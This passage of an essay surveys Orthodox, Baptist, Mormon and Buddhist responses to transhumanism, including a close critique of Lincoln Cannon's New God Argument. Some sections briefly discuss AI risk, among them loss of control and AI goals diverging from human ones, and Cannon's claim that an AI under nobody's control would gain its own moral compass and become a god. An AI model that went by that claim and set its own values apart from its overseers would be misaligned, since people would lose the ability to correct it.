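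This argument depends on the claim that something inorganic can never become part of an animal. People with pacemakers and metal hips are plainly alive, so a few inorganic parts do no harm. It is hard to say how many would be too many, and why a brain cell should matter more than a hip.

### Why Orthodox Christians want the goal but reject the means

Walker says that Christians regard human nature as "fixed and inviolable in its spiritual core". Orthodox theologians would describe human nature differently, because in their doctrine of theosis God transforms it. The Romanian theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, whom Metanexus quotes, describes the greatest possible union with God "without the human being thereby being dissolved into God". He thought God intended this union for the whole created world, from which humanity cannot be separated. An Orthodox Christian therefore can't object to transhumanism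 simply because it would change human nature.

Orthodox Christians object that only God can bring the change about, and that people receive it by cooperating with grace through prayer, fasting, the sacraments and a long struggle against passions such as greed and anger. A pill that removed anger might make someone easier to live with, but it would not teach them to forgive, and in the Orthodox view it would not bring them closer to God.

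Irenaeus, who gave theosis its classic formula, thought God showed mercy when he barred Adam from the tree of life, because otherwise Adam would have remained a sinner for ever. Peters's "unredeemed immortality" is the same idea some 1,800 years later. Irenaeus's argument implies that ending ageing before people are holy would be a mistake, but it is hardly a reason for a doctor to let a patient die at 80 rather than 100.

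Orthodox tradition allows some physical techniques in prayer. Fourteenth-century monks on Mount Athos prayed in a fixed posture and controlled their breathing. Critics mocked them, and the theologian Gregory Palamas defended the practice as a way to gather one's attention, while denying that it could produce the vision of God. A Christian transhumanist could say the same of a device that helped people concentrate. Orthodox critics would probably reply that breathing exercises require effort and humility, which a device might not.

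In Russia the objection is also political. Patriarch Kirill of Moscow presents Russia as the defender of Christian values against a West that has turned from God, and he treats transhumanism as one result of that turn. Yet Russian conservatives have their own tradition of placing hope in technology. In an essay that ISCAST cites, Juliette Faure calls Russian cosmism, the school of thought that began with Fedorov, "a national mythology against transhumanism". The Christian Transhumanist Association also claims Fedorov as a forerunner.

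Kirill's politics are a reason to be careful about treating his speeches as the Orthodox view. He has no authority over most of the other Orthodox churches, and his church broke off communion with the Patriarchate of Constantinople in 2018. But the theological objection is much older than his quarrel with the West, and people who reject his politics can still accept that objection.

### What Baptists and evangelicals have officially said

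Protestant denominations have said more about AI than about human enhancement. In 2019 the ERLC, the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* with more than 70 signatories. The statement welcomes AI in medicine, but denies that people can ultimately eradicate death and disease apart from Christ, and rejects the use of medical AI to improve or complete human beings. Of the official texts, it comes closest to answering transhumanism directly.

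The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, followed with a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, at its annual meeting in New Orleans on 13 and 14 June 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) reported that it was believed to be the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The resolution calls for "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". It says that human worth is based on the image of God and is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society", and that no technology will ever usurp God's power.

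The resolution does not mention transhumanism or enhancement, and the convention's resolutions do not bind its churches. Redding could agree with most of this resolution. He too traces technology to the image of God and wants Christians involved early, because engineers and companies make many of the important decisions before the public notices. His association now lists AI first on its home page, under the title *AI could remake the world—or end it*.

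### The premises that divide them

The deepest disagreement is about whether God's work and human work compete. Winyard writes that God is jealous and won't share his glory with people who imitate his works. On that premise, the more closely a technology resembles something God has promised, the more suspicious Christians should be of it. Ronald Cole-Turner, who also advises the association, holds that God's grace always reaches us through created things, and that technology can be one of them. He agrees with Winyard that the final hope is beyond what creation can achieve by itself. But if grace can work through technology, God may have a part in what humans make.

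Cole-Turner's premise still leaves Christians to decide which technologies God is working through. He would judge attempts at transformation by whether they benefit people and society, a test an atheist could apply equally well. Winyard says God has set moral and physical limits that people must not overthrow, but he doesn't say where the physical limits are or how Christians should view particular enhancements.

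They also disagree about what the future holds before Christ returns. The association wants Christians to help improve the present world and rejects what it calls "escapist" religion, which expects God to replace the world soon. Winyard is not an escapist, since he thinks technology can relieve suffering and Christians should shape culture, but he does not count such work as part of salvation. He and Redding could both welcome a drug that slowed ageing, Winyard as a good medicine and Redding as a small beginning of the renewal that Christ promised.

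## Why did Mormonism produce an organised transhumanist movement?

Catholics reject self-deification because they believe, with Aquinas, that an infinite distance separates creatures from God, but Mormons do not believe in that distance. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught that God was once as humans are now, so Mormons can hope to become what God is in roughly the way that children become adults. In 2006 a few Mormons founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members argue that technology is one of the means of becoming like God.

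Smith published the Book of Mormon in 1830. He described it as his translation of golden plates on which an ancient American prophet had recorded his people's history, including a visit from the risen Christ. After a mob killed Smith in 1844, Brigham Young led most of his followers to what is now Utah. Their church, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, is by far the largest Mormon denomination and had over 15 million members by 2016.

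### A God who was once human

The association's best-known thinker is Lincoln Cannon, a software engineer and church member who co-founded it and was its president until 2016. Cannon's *Mormon Transhumanism* (2022) explains the doctrines behind the movement and cites scripture for nearly every claim.

In Mormon teaching, God has a body as tangible as a human one, and minds are material too. The main Catholic objection to mind uploading therefore doesn't apply, because there is no immaterial soul to leave out. But Smith taught that spirit is a finer kind of matter, so a Mormon could still object that an upload would copy the information in a brain and leave the spirit behind.

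Mormons also believe that matter has always existed and that God organised it out of chaos, rather than making the world from nothing. For Catholics, only God can create in the strict sense. But if creating means organising existing matter, engineers do the same kind of thing on a much smaller scale.

The most important doctrine is exaltation, the Mormon form of theosis. Lorenzo Snow, a later president of the church, summed it up in a couplet: as man is, God once was, and as God is, man may become. Cannon concludes that God became God, that this had happened before, and that it should happen again. Orthodox Christians also hope to share in God's life, but they believe that God has always been God and that humans will never be what he is by nature.

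Mormons have their own version of Fedorov's common task. They research their family histories so that they can be baptised on behalf of ancestors who died outside the faith. Brigham Young went further and spoke of resurrection as an ordinance, a religious rite that people would one day perform for each other. Cannon connects these practices with technology in a story about the future, where software that searches genealogical records eventually leads to machines that can reconstruct the dead one by one.

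The revolutions in biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology in the same story come from Kurzweil, and almost every step has a verse of scripture attached. At the climax, humans meet a vast mind that embodies the whole world, which Cannon identifies as the return of Christ. Many Latter-day Saints would struggle to recognise this as the event they are waiting for. Cannon calls such stories myths and says the only certainty about them is that they are deficient.

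These doctrines explain why a Mormon can defend transhumanism so easily, but not why anyone organised a movement. By 2006, Mormons had believed in exaltation for more than 160 years, and nearly all of them are still not transhumanists. But there was now a secular transhumanist movement to join, and Kurzweil's bestseller had just brought its ideas to a mass audience. A few Mormons who worked with technology noticed that secular transhumanists were describing a future something like the Mormon heaven.

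### A few hundred members

The founders were cautious at first, and members of the association published an early article without their names. A reader complained that anonymity suggested bad motives, that the article contained nothing new, and that transhumanists wanted to conquer nature. In *Responding to No Substitute*, Cannon (2007) thanked the reader for showing how members could explain themselves better. By 2010 the association was confident enough to sponsor a conference in Salt Lake City on transhumanism and spirituality, where Prisco announced his Turing Church. According to Cannon (2010), in *Responding to the Rise of Techno-Gods*, one critic, the editor of the journal *Forcing Change*, drove for two days to attend.

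In 2016 Cannon put the membership "in the hundreds" and called the association the largest network of religious transhumanists. Even 1,000 members would have been only one for every 15,000 Latter-day Saints. *The Mormon Transhumanist Association*, a post published between 2012 and 2016 on the conservative Mormon blog Millennial Star, reports that 73 percent of members were Latter-day Saints and 73 percent were theists.

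About a quarter of the members did not believe in God, even though the association's Affirmation calls science and technology "among the means ordained of God" for exalting people and their world. Cannon's account of God helps explain this. He says that God is at least a "posthuman projection", an image of what people want to become. In his view, someone can take the image seriously without believing that anybody has yet lived up to it, though he himself thinks others already have.

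The association is independent of the church, and some Latter-day Saints are suspicious of it. One commenter on the blog post compared transhumanists to the builders of the Tower of Babel, who tried to climb to heaven instead of waiting for God. Cannon replied that people build temples too, and that Babel was wrong because of its builders' intentions. Another commenter said the association "gives me the creeps" and that the church did not need an unofficial helper. This commenter already had scripture to read, ancestors to trace and about twenty hours of church conference to watch each year, and saw no need to add to the gospel.

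The first critic also asked why a mobile phone should make someone "transhuman" if the printing press did not make Luther so. Cannon answered that Luther was transhuman too, because all humans use tools to change themselves. This definition is too broad to distinguish Cannon from his critic, though they still disagree about whether to end ageing. Winyard criticised a similarly broad definition among Christian transhumanists.

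### What the church says about AI

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has said a good deal about AI, most of it practical. On 13 March 2024 two of its leaders, Gerrit Gong and John Pingree, introduced AI principles to its employees worldwide. Gong is one of the church's twelve apostles, who rank just below its presidency. The *Church Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage Guide* requires the church to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, label AI content that could mislead them, protect sacred and personal information, and test what its systems produce. The church has since said that it won't use AI to create images of Jesus or to prepare talks for its conferences. Deseret News (2026), a newspaper the church owns, reports that leaders of other faiths hope to learn from these policies, although they see obstacles to copying them.

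Church leaders generally welcome the technology but worry that it could encourage spiritual laziness. According to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the apostle David Bednar has taught that advances such as AI are part of how God is "hastening His work in the latter days". He has also taught that there are no spiritual shortcuts. In March 2026 another apostle, Quentin Cook, told students at Brigham Young University to use technology "as a servant, not a master". Daily Herald's *We can embrace this opportunity* (2026) reports that Gong told the university's faculty in August that AI was among their "greatest opportunities".

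The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Elder Gong shares guiding principles on artificial intelligence* (2024) welcomed the church's principles and described AI as a way to expand human intelligence and agency. But Gong and Cannon understand AI very differently. Deseret News (2025) quotes Gong as saying that divine and human intelligence "are not and cannot be artificial", and that AI cannot in any fundamental way enter into covenants. For Latter-day Saints, covenants are binding promises between God and a person, and nobody reaches exaltation without them, so if Gong is right, an AI cannot become a god, however intelligent it is.

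In *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2025) calls AI our "spirit child" and says it should become God with us. He presents this as a careful reading of Gong's 2025 speech in Istanbul, which Cannon thinks may be the most important speech on AI by any leader of the church. Gong said that humans can create AI but "AI cannot create God", and that an AI has only the moral principles its makers put into it. He also asked that no small group decide those principles. Cannon reasons that an AI under nobody's central control would have its own moral compass, and so would be on the way to becoming a moral agent.

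Gong's words don't support this. In *AI is not value–neutral*, Gong (2026) describes the compass he wants as the product of a broad human conversation, and a person can want many people to choose an AI's values without wanting the AI to choose them. Cannon has a better argument from Mormon scripture, according to which God gave humans knowledge when he created them but agency only later, in Eden. If a mind can gain agency, an AI might gain it too. But Mormons also believe that each human began as an eternal intelligence that God organised into a spirit, and there is no obvious way to find out whether training a neural network does anything similar.

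### Does Mormonism require transhumanism?

Some members of the association claim that nobody can be a Mormon without being a transhumanist, at least implicitly. Cannon admits that this is controversial, but he gives a short argument for it:

1. God commands people to take part in his work, using the means he has ordained.
2. Those means include science and technology.
3. God's work is to help others become gods.
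4. Every god has a glorified and immortal body.
5. Therefore God commands people to use science and technology to help one another gain such bodies.

Cannon supports each premise from scripture. For the second, he cites the story of Nephi, a Book of Mormon prophet whom God told to build a ship to bring his family to the promised land. Most Christians could accept the first two premises, but the last two are distinctively Mormon and make the conclusion sound like transhumanism.

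The argument is weakest at the step that combines them. God told Nephi to cross the sea by ship, but it does not follow that Nephi should have used a ship for every other part of God's work. A Latter-day Saint might think that God ordained medicine to relieve sickness but the resurrection to make bodies immortal. Cannon can answer that Brigham Young expected humans to help with the resurrection too. But Young meant a rite that God would authorise people to perform, so the answer works only if God can authorise laboratory work in the same way.

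Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which technologies to use. A Mormon doctor who has never heard of transhumanism already helps people's bodies last longer. The fourth premise supports research on ageing but counts against any plan to live as software without a body.

### The New God Argument

Cannon's other argument, the New God Argument, is for transhumanists of any religion or none. He wants to show them that their own hopes commit them to something like faith in God. He first put the argument on his website in 2010 and published it as a chapter with Joseph West in 2012. He has revised it several times, and the version below comes from his 2022 chapter.

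It relies on some unusual definitions. "Posthumanity" means the evolutionary descendants of humanity, and "superhumanity" means posthumanity that is superintelligent, or more intelligent than its ancestors in every way. Compassion is the capacity to help others achieve their goals, or to refrain from getting in their way. God is a superhumanity that is more compassionate than we are and that created our world. The argument starts from what Cannon calls the faith assumption:

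1. Humanity will not die out before it evolves into superhumanity.

The compassion argument adds two more assumptions:

2. At least one of the following is true: humanity will probably die out first; superhumanity would probably have no more decentralised destructive capacity than we have; or superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than us.
3. Superhumanity would probably have more decentralised destructive capacity than we have.
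4. So superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than us.

The creation argument has the same form:

5. At least one of the following is true: humanity will probably die out first; superhumanity would probably not create many worlds that emulate its own evolutionary history; or superhumanity probably created our world.
6. Superhumanity probably would create many such worlds.
7. So superhumanity probably created our world.

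The God conclusion joins the two results:

8. Superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than us, and superhumanity probably created our world.

Both halves work by elimination. The faith assumption rules out the first possibility in each list, and the next assumption rules out the second, leaving only the third.

Cannon offers the faith assumption without proof. He thinks that while the question remains open, there can be good practical or moral reasons to act as though humanity will survive. This is reasonable advice, since people who expect to die out may not try very hard to survive. But reasons to act as if something is true are not evidence for it. Someone who accepts the assumption on these grounds should accept the argument's conclusion in the same way, as a reason to live as if there were a God.

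### How many histories would be emulated?

The creation argument adapts Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations like ours arise naturally, that 999 of them die out, and that the survivor runs 10,000 detailed emulations of histories like its own. There are then 1,000 original histories and 10,000 emulated ones, so about 91 percent are emulated. If the people in them are conscious and cannot tell which kind of history they are in, each of them should think it about 91 percent likely that theirs is an emulation, and so should we.

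More generally, if a fraction *p* of civilisations survives and each survivor runs an average of *N* emulated histories, the emulated share of all histories is *pN* / (*pN* + 1). This is more than half when *pN* exceeds 1. In the example, *pN* is 10. If the survivor ran only 100 emulations, *pN* would be 0.1, and only 1 history in 11 would be emulated.

The result therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. Survivors might decide that such emulations would use too many resources, or that they would be too cruel, since an accurate emulation of human history would include the Black Death. Computers might also be unable to produce consciousness. Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the stage where they could run such simulations, almost none of those that do are interested in running them, or we are almost certainly living in one.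 Cannon goes further by assuming that the first two are false.

The creation argument also needs less than the faith assumption, because it requires only that some civilisation survives. In the example, 999 civilisations in 1,000 die out, so ours probably would too, but we would still probably be living in an emulation.

Many religious readers dislike the idea that we live in a simulation, regardless of the numbers. In *Criticisms*, a list of his replies to opponents, Cannon recalls that the Mormon writer Blake Ostler called him insane for believing this and repeated the charge on a podcast about a decade later.

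### Wójtowicz's objections

The most thorough criticism of the argument is *Lincoln Cannon’s Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025) by Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher at the University of Silesia in Poland. Wójtowicz rewrites each step in logical notation and finds that the argument is valid only if "probably" means a probability above 50 percent. He cites a survey in which most people took the word to mean 75 to 80 percent, though some answers were as low as 45. If 45 percent is enough, then an event and its opposite can both be probable, and the argument's process of elimination fails. In *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* (2025), Cannon accepts the clarification, which does not weaken his argument, since few people call something probable when they think it more likely not to happen.

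Wójtowicz's stronger objection is to Cannon's argument about compassion. Cannon argues that as destructive power spreads to more people, a civilisation will wreck itself or stagnate unless its members become more compassionate, so any civilisation that lasts must have become so. Cannon adds that violence seems to have declined as governments have grown more powerful. Wójtowicz agrees that our descendants will probably be better at destroying things, but he finds Cannon's reasons for expecting them to be kinder "hardly convincing".

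Such a civilisation might also survive without kindness, if its members invented better defences or watched each other so closely that nobody could launch an attack. Cannon (2019) tries to strengthen the step with two ideas from AI research. The orthogonality hypothesis is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The convergence hypothesis is that minds with different final goals will still want many of the same things along the way, such as staying alive. From these he argues that superintelligences of similar power would almost certainly cooperate, because none could get what it wanted by fighting all the others.

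That may be so, but cooperation between equals does not protect anyone weaker. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without going to war with one another, and invited no Africans. People in an emulated history would be far weaker still, since they could not threaten the beings who ran the computer. So the compassion argument gives superhumans a reason to treat each other well but no reason to treat us well, even though we are supposed to have faith in them.

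Cannon's definition of compassion obscures this problem. A superintelligence would almost certainly have a greater capacity to help others achieve their goals, because it would be better at almost everything. But it might not use that capacity, just as a tyrant with full granaries might not feed the hungry. If compassion only means capacity, the conclusion is nearly true by definition and isn't reassuring. It would be reassuring if compassion meant using that capacity for others' good, but that claim needs a better argument. Cannon has said he wants to define the word more fully and emphasise observable behaviour, which would help.

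Wójtowicz also objects that the argument is pointless because its first line already asks readers to believe in superhumanity, which is what it wants them to believe in. The objection is partly right, since a reader who doubts the first line has no reason to accept the conclusion. Cannon acknowledges this by presenting the argument as showing what follows *if* we trust in our superhuman potential. But the first line is about our descendants, and an atheist can accept it without believing that any superhuman exists now, created the world or cares about anybody. Those claims come from the later steps. Wójtowicz's objection depends on treating "superhumanity" and "God" as the same, whereas by Cannon's definition only a compassionate superhumanity that created our world counts as God.

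### Can superhumanity be both our descendant and our creator?

Wójtowicz also sees a contradiction. According to the first line, superhumanity comes from humanity, but according to the seventh, humanity comes from superhumanity.

Cannon replies that superhumanity can exist before and after us "in different instantiations", and this answers the charge. An earlier humanity could have evolved into superhumans who created our world, and we could evolve into different superhumans who create another, just as children become parents without becoming their own ancestors. Wójtowicz considers this possibility and points out that the earlier superhumans would need an earlier humanity of their own, but he does not explain why that would be a contradiction.

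The series must then either go back forever or begin with a humanity that nobody created. Cannon can accept either, because his story of creation starts with "Gods of Gods" who have no beginning, and Mormons do not expect God to explain why matter exists. Catholics do expect this, so they would see even a kind and powerful superhumanity as another creature that needs a creator.

The reply creates a different difficulty. Once the two superhumanities are different beings, the compassion argument is about our descendants and the creation argument is about our makers. The conclusion combines the two arguments, but our descendants' kindness is no evidence that our makers are kind. To repair this, Cannon has to apply the compassion argument to every civilisation that survives its own weapons, including the one that made us. This is a natural extension and seems to be what he intends, but it again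 raises the question of whether our makers would be kind to people who could not hurt them.

### Are two probable conclusions enough?

God, as Cannon defines the word, exists only if superhumans made us and those superhumans were compassionate. Each claim could be probable without both being probable together. For example, if each has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the God of the argument would probably not exist.

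The last line of the argument is still valid, because it states only that each claim is probable. But Cannon then infers a creator who is also compassionate, and two claims can each be probable without their combination being probable. If the claims are independent and equally probable, each would need a probability above about 0.71 for both to be more likely than not.

However, the claims may not be independent. With two probabilities of 0.6, the chance that both are true could be as high as 0.6, if compassion and world-making always went together, or as low as 0.2, if they tended to exclude each other. There is some reason to think they would exclude each other, because kinder descendants might be less willing to run a history full of plague and slavery, particularly if it copied their own and they knew roughly what was coming.

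Mormons have an answer to this in the story of a council in heaven before the world began. God's children considered a plan that would allow great joy and terrible misery and would produce new creators, and another that would keep everyone safe, with no real losses or gains. God chose the first. If compassionate beings would choose it too, they might create worlds like ours after all. But a reader who accepts that story already believes in God, and the New God Argument was meant to persuade people who don't.

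Cannon could avoid the problem by defending stronger conclusions. If each had a probability of at least 0.8, the probability that both were true would be at least 0.6, however they were related. He would then need to show that superhumans are very likely to be compassionate towards us and very likely to have made us, but so far he has argued only that each is probable.

### Cannon on superintelligence

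Cannon has also debated theologians about whether humans should want to become superhuman. One is Levi Checketts, a Catholic theologian whose *Homo Gubernator as a Teilhardian-Catholic Response to Transhumanism* appeared in the same 2022 volume as Cannon's chapter. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *artificial intelligence* page, Cannon responded to a critique by Checketts by saying that it mischaracterised his views, but that the two share some ground on superhumanity and on the Logos, the divine Word that John's Gospel identifies with Christ. Cannon's related article, *My Affirmation of Superhumanity*, supports using AI to make humanity superhuman and relies on the Mormon doctrine of theosis to challenge other theologians' accounts of dignity.

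A Catholic and a Mormon could plausibly find common ground in Teilhard, who also expected humans to draw together into something greater than themselves. But Teilhard's Omega was always God, whereas Cannon believes God developed into godhood. This difference affects what each side can mean by human dignity. For Pope Leo, human worth is a reason not to surpass humanity. Mormons believe humans are the young of the gods, so for them respecting human worth includes letting humans grow. *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (Cannon 2026) describes the Christian humanism recommended by an article in *Comment* magazine as only "a conservative pit stop" on a longer road.

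Cannon's recent writing is more urgent. *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion* (2026) warns that the chance to shape superhuman intelligence is passing. Cannon argues that whole communities become like God, and that Mormons who think of exaltation as a personal reward and transhumanists who think of enhancement as a private upgrade have both missed this. He thinks the main danger from AI is that its interests will diverge from ours, and that the remedy is to integrate human and machine intelligence as closely as possible. He thinks religion should guide this integration because it is the most powerful social technology people have.

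This is compatible with the New God Argument, which concludes that superhumanity would probably be compassionate if we survive to become it. Cannon can believe that while fearing that we won't survive. His remedy, joining our minds to machines, is less convincing. If the machines' goals differed from ours, joining with them would give them more influence over us. Somebody would have to bring the goals into line first, which is the problem he wants integration to solve.

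Other members of the association are more worried about the machines themselves. Evan Hadfield, who spoke at its 2024 conference, considers sufficiently advanced AI a significant threat to human flourishing, with dangers including loss of control and concentrated power. Cannon shares the concern about concentrated power, and wants many people and many systems to share control of AI so that nobody can rule the rest. He compares AI governance to the council in heaven, where Satan wanted to take away human agency. But by Cannon's own compassion argument, a civilisation where many people hold destructive power will destroy itself or stagnate unless its members become kinder. Spreading control of AI would guard against a tyrant, but it would also give more people the means to do great harm before anyone knew whether they had become kind enough to be trusted with it.

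## Do Buddhism and transhumanism share the same aims?

Mormons hope to become gods, and traditional Buddhists believe that people often do, since a good life can lead to rebirth in a heaven. But in the Buddhist view, becoming a god doesn't free anyone from death and rebirth. The gods enjoy themselves for a very long time, then die and are reborn, often somewhere worse. A Buddhist can therefore agree that people might one day live for thousands of years in great comfort, and still doubt that this would do them much good.

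The Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BC, began his teaching with *dukkha*, usually translated as "suffering", though the word also covers the milder dissatisfaction of not getting what we want. He taught that dukkha comes from craving, and that we crave partly because we believe we have a lasting self to protect. According to the teaching of no-self, experience consists only of physical and mental processes that cause one another, with no permanent, independent self underlying them. Most Buddhists believe that these processes lead to a new life after death. Nirvana is the end of craving, and with it the end of samsara, the cycle of rebirth.

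### The case of Hughes and LaTorra

James Hughes, the sociologist who traces transhumanism to ancient wishes found in many cultures, is a former Buddhist monk. According to Buddhistdoor Global's *The Techno-Optimist*, he went to Sri Lanka in 1983 to join a Buddhist land-reform movement and briefly took vows there. He wrote critically about monks' role in the civil war, and left a day before the authorities were due to arrest him. Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest who used to run a Zen centre in New Mexico, signed up for cryonics in 2000, four years before his ordination.

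LaTorra argues that both movements start from suffering and try to reduce it, though by different methods. *Religious Transhumanism 7* (Patheos, 2023) quotes him as saying that Buddhists renounce desires, while transhumanists look for ways to fulfil them completely. He illustrates the difference with an old saying that to walk in comfort, it is better to cover your feet than the whole earth (Prisco, 2015, *Michael LaTorra explains Buddhist Transhumanism in a nutshell*). Many transhumanists would rather cover the earth. LaTorra would do both, giving everyone shoes and making large areas soft enough for bare feet.

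LaTorra thinks technology can help most in the early and middle stages of Buddhist practice. Monks share their chores so that they have time to meditate and study. If machines provided wealth without work, everybody could have that time, though they would still need good teachers. Free time doesn't guarantee practice, since rich people already have it and mostly spend it on other things. According to tradition, the Buddha grew up in luxury and had to leave it. But LaTorra needs to claim only that abundance would make practice possible for more people, and hunger and illness probably prevent it more often than comfort does.

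Hughes adds an argument about authenticity. Some people refuse psychiatric drugs because they fear they would no longer be themselves, while others with severe depression say they are their true selves only on the drug. Hughes told Richard Eskow, who interviewed him for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* in 2010, that a Buddhist might reply "you're not your 'true self' either time". If nobody has an authentic self, enhancement can't damage it. This answers a common objection to enhancement without giving a reason to pursue it.

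Hughes's most striking evidence, in *Buddhism and Our Posthuman Future* (2019), is a Buddhist prophecy that humans will live for 80,000 years in a future utopia on Earth. He adds that Buddhists have never objected to living longer through medicine. The prophecy comes from an early scripture, the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, and its details suit transhumanism less well. Lifespans in the story shrink to ten years as people grow crueller and lengthen again as they behave better, so long life results from virtue, not invention. People who live for 80,000 years still suffer from desire, hunger and old age. A new Buddha, Maitreya, comes to teach them, and their king gives away his palace to become a monk. Hughes is right that Buddhists can welcome a very long life, but in this story it does not solve the main problem, which is suffering.

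### The Cyborg Buddha project

In March 2007 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes directs, launched the Cyborg Buddha project. According to IEET (2007), Hughes, LaTorra and the Buddhist blogger George Dvorsky would lead it, and people of any faith or none could join. The project was meant to promote discussion of how brain technologies might affect happiness, spirituality, moral behaviour and meditation. Hughes also planned a book called *Cyborg Buddha*, and later said on the podcast Future Thinkers that it was long overdue.

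Hughes (2012) made his most concrete proposals in *Using Neurotechnologies to Develop Virtues*, a paper on moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people behave better. He takes the ten "perfections" that a future Buddha develops, such as generosity, patience and wisdom, and looks for genes and brain chemicals that might affect them. For concentration, he suggests that the drug modafinil could help people meditate and stay mindful. For self-discipline, he cites an experiment in which changing one gene made males of a promiscuous vole species monogamous. For wisdom, he thinks altering half a dozen of the most powerful intelligence genes would have a dramatic effect.

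Later research has undermined much of this science. Geneticists have found that intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so there are no half-dozen powerful genes to alter. Many studies linking a single gene to a complicated trait have failed to replicate, and the theory that self-control uses up the brain's glucose, which Hughes also cites, has also fared poorly. These failures make his programme much harder to carry out, but they don't affect whether a Buddhist should want it to succeed.

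Hughes thinks a Buddhist should take a drug that makes them more compassionate. He compares someone who is compassionate only while taking a drug to a diabetic who depends on insulin. In *Buddhism and Cognitive Enhancement* (Hughes 2012), he expects brain technologies to serve at first as "temporary spiritual training wheels" and perhaps later as the main way people change themselves. He also worries that people will become addicted to artificial bliss. He told Eskow that magnetic stimulation of the brain can produce a wonderful sense of oneness, but that this isn't enlightenment because it doesn't help people behave better or relate to their children.

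Some transhumanists dream of an "Enlightenment Machine" that would turn anybody into a Buddha. LaTorra doubts it is possible, though he would change his mind if someone demonstrated one. Meditation harms some people, and he suggests that brain technology might help show who should practise differently or not at all.

### Western and Asian Buddhism

Hughes calls his own approach a "modern, Western interpretation" that borrows freely from several traditions. The philosopher Evan Thompson uses the term "Buddhist modernism" for Buddhism interpreted through neuroscience and other modern ideas, as distinct from the religion of monasteries and of families who have been Buddhist for generations. Buddhist modernism also has Asian roots. Tormen (2023), in *Buddhism Has Always Been Posthuman*, cites Bruno Lo Turco, who thinks that Asian Buddhists began promoting Buddhism as a "scientific religion" around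 1900, when they saw that science had weakened Christianity.

Most Buddhists live in Asia, and neither Hughes nor LaTorra speaks for an Asian institution. Tormen cites a study that found wide acceptance of genetic enhancement in Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam and South Korea, and takes this as a sign of Buddhist influence. But South Korea has more Christians than Buddhists, and people in poor countries may favour new medicine for reasons unrelated to religion.

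### Does meditation have a goal?

The sharpest Zen criticism of the project, Evans's *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha* (2014), appeared in the IEET's own journal. Evans objects to transhumanists who treat meditation as a software upgrade. In the Soto school of Zen, seated meditation, or *zazen*, has no purpose beyond itself. Students attend to their breath and posture, and let fears and temptations come and go. Evans quotes Dogen, who founded the school in thirteenth-century Japan and described a practice that "does not seek to make a buddha". Evans objects that transhumanists are waiting for a future in which they will be something other than human, while Zen students try to be fully present and fully human now.

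Evans describes Soto Zen fairly, but he is wrong to call zazen "the core practice of Buddhism", since most Buddhists have never practised it. The Buddha compared his teaching to a raft for crossing a river, which is a means to an end. Millions of Pure Land Buddhists in East Asia hope for rebirth in a paradise where enlightenment is easier to reach, and Hughes describes his own programme as a "Pure Land effort".

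Even a Soto Zen student can accept most enhancements. Evans objects to meditating for gain, but a student could take a drug to slow ageing without thinking it had anything to do with zazen, just as they could take an antibiotic. Evans's better point is that people should not confuse a moment of enlightenment with a permanent technological transformation. Judging by his remark about magnetic stimulation, Hughes would probably agree.

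### Can a device do the work of meditation?

Borrmann (2023) makes a more general objection in *Reflections on Perspectives of Transhumanism, Buddhist Transhumanism, and Buddhist Modernism*, a discussion note in the journal *NanoEthics*. Transhumanists want to change the conditions people live in, whereas Buddhists want to change how people relate to those conditions. For example, someone with chronic pain might take a pill, or might learn to feel the pain without adding fear and resentment to it, a skill that still works when the pills run out.

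Borrmann concludes that a device could not liberate anyone who remained dependent on it. Nirvana does not depend on any cause or condition, so a calm that depends on an implant's battery cannot be nirvana. A Buddhist would also try not to get stuck in any mood, including a blissful one, so a device that kept its owner permanently happy would be a trap.

This is a strong objection to Hughes's idea that technology might become the main method of self-transformation. It is much weaker against devices used only as training wheels. The Buddha advised people to leave the raft behind once they had crossed the river, and a device that taught someone to concentrate and was then put away would be no worse than a good teacher. Buddhists also cannot easily object that devices are unnatural or too quick. Tormen points out that Buddhists have long used fasting, sleeplessness and breath control to alter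 their minds, and that Tibetans describe tantra as a shortcut that achieves in one lifetime what otherwise takes three immeasurable aeons.

Buddhists have traditionally distinguished calm, which relieves suffering for a while, from insight, which removes its cause. Tormen wants them to judge enhancements by that distinction. By this standard, a drug that makes people serene can at most prepare them for insight, and existing devices do little more than make people serene.

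### Tormen on consciousness

Tormen is mostly friendly to transhumanism. He thinks it shares an ethics of reducing suffering for all sentient beings with Mahayana Buddhism, the tradition found mainly in East Asia and Tibet. But he complains that transhumanists talk about conscious machines and uploaded minds without working out what consciousness is. He quotes Kurzweil, who said in 2012 that if a system is as intelligent as a human and convincing in its emotional responses, "then my belief is, it is conscious". Kurzweil's criteria describe how the system behaves, but Tormen wants to know whether it experiences anything.

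Tibetan scholars define mind as that which is clear and knows. "Clear" means that it has no physical form and makes experience possible. If they are right, copying a brain's working patterns would not necessarily copy the mind. Tormen is justified in asking transhumanists for an argument here, but the Tibetan definition doesn't provide one either. It assumes that mind is different from matter, which Kurzweil would dispute.

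He also proposes scanning the brains of Tibetan meditators who are said to remain aware in dreamless sleep, without thoughts, images or a sense of self. The scans might show which brain activity goes with bare awareness, but they could not settle whether a computer, which has no brain activity, is aware.

### Uploading without a self

Suppose a company scans a woman's brain, destroying it in the process, and runs the result on a computer. The upload remembers her childhood and asks after her husband. Western philosophers would ask whether the upload is really her, and what to say if the company ran two copies.

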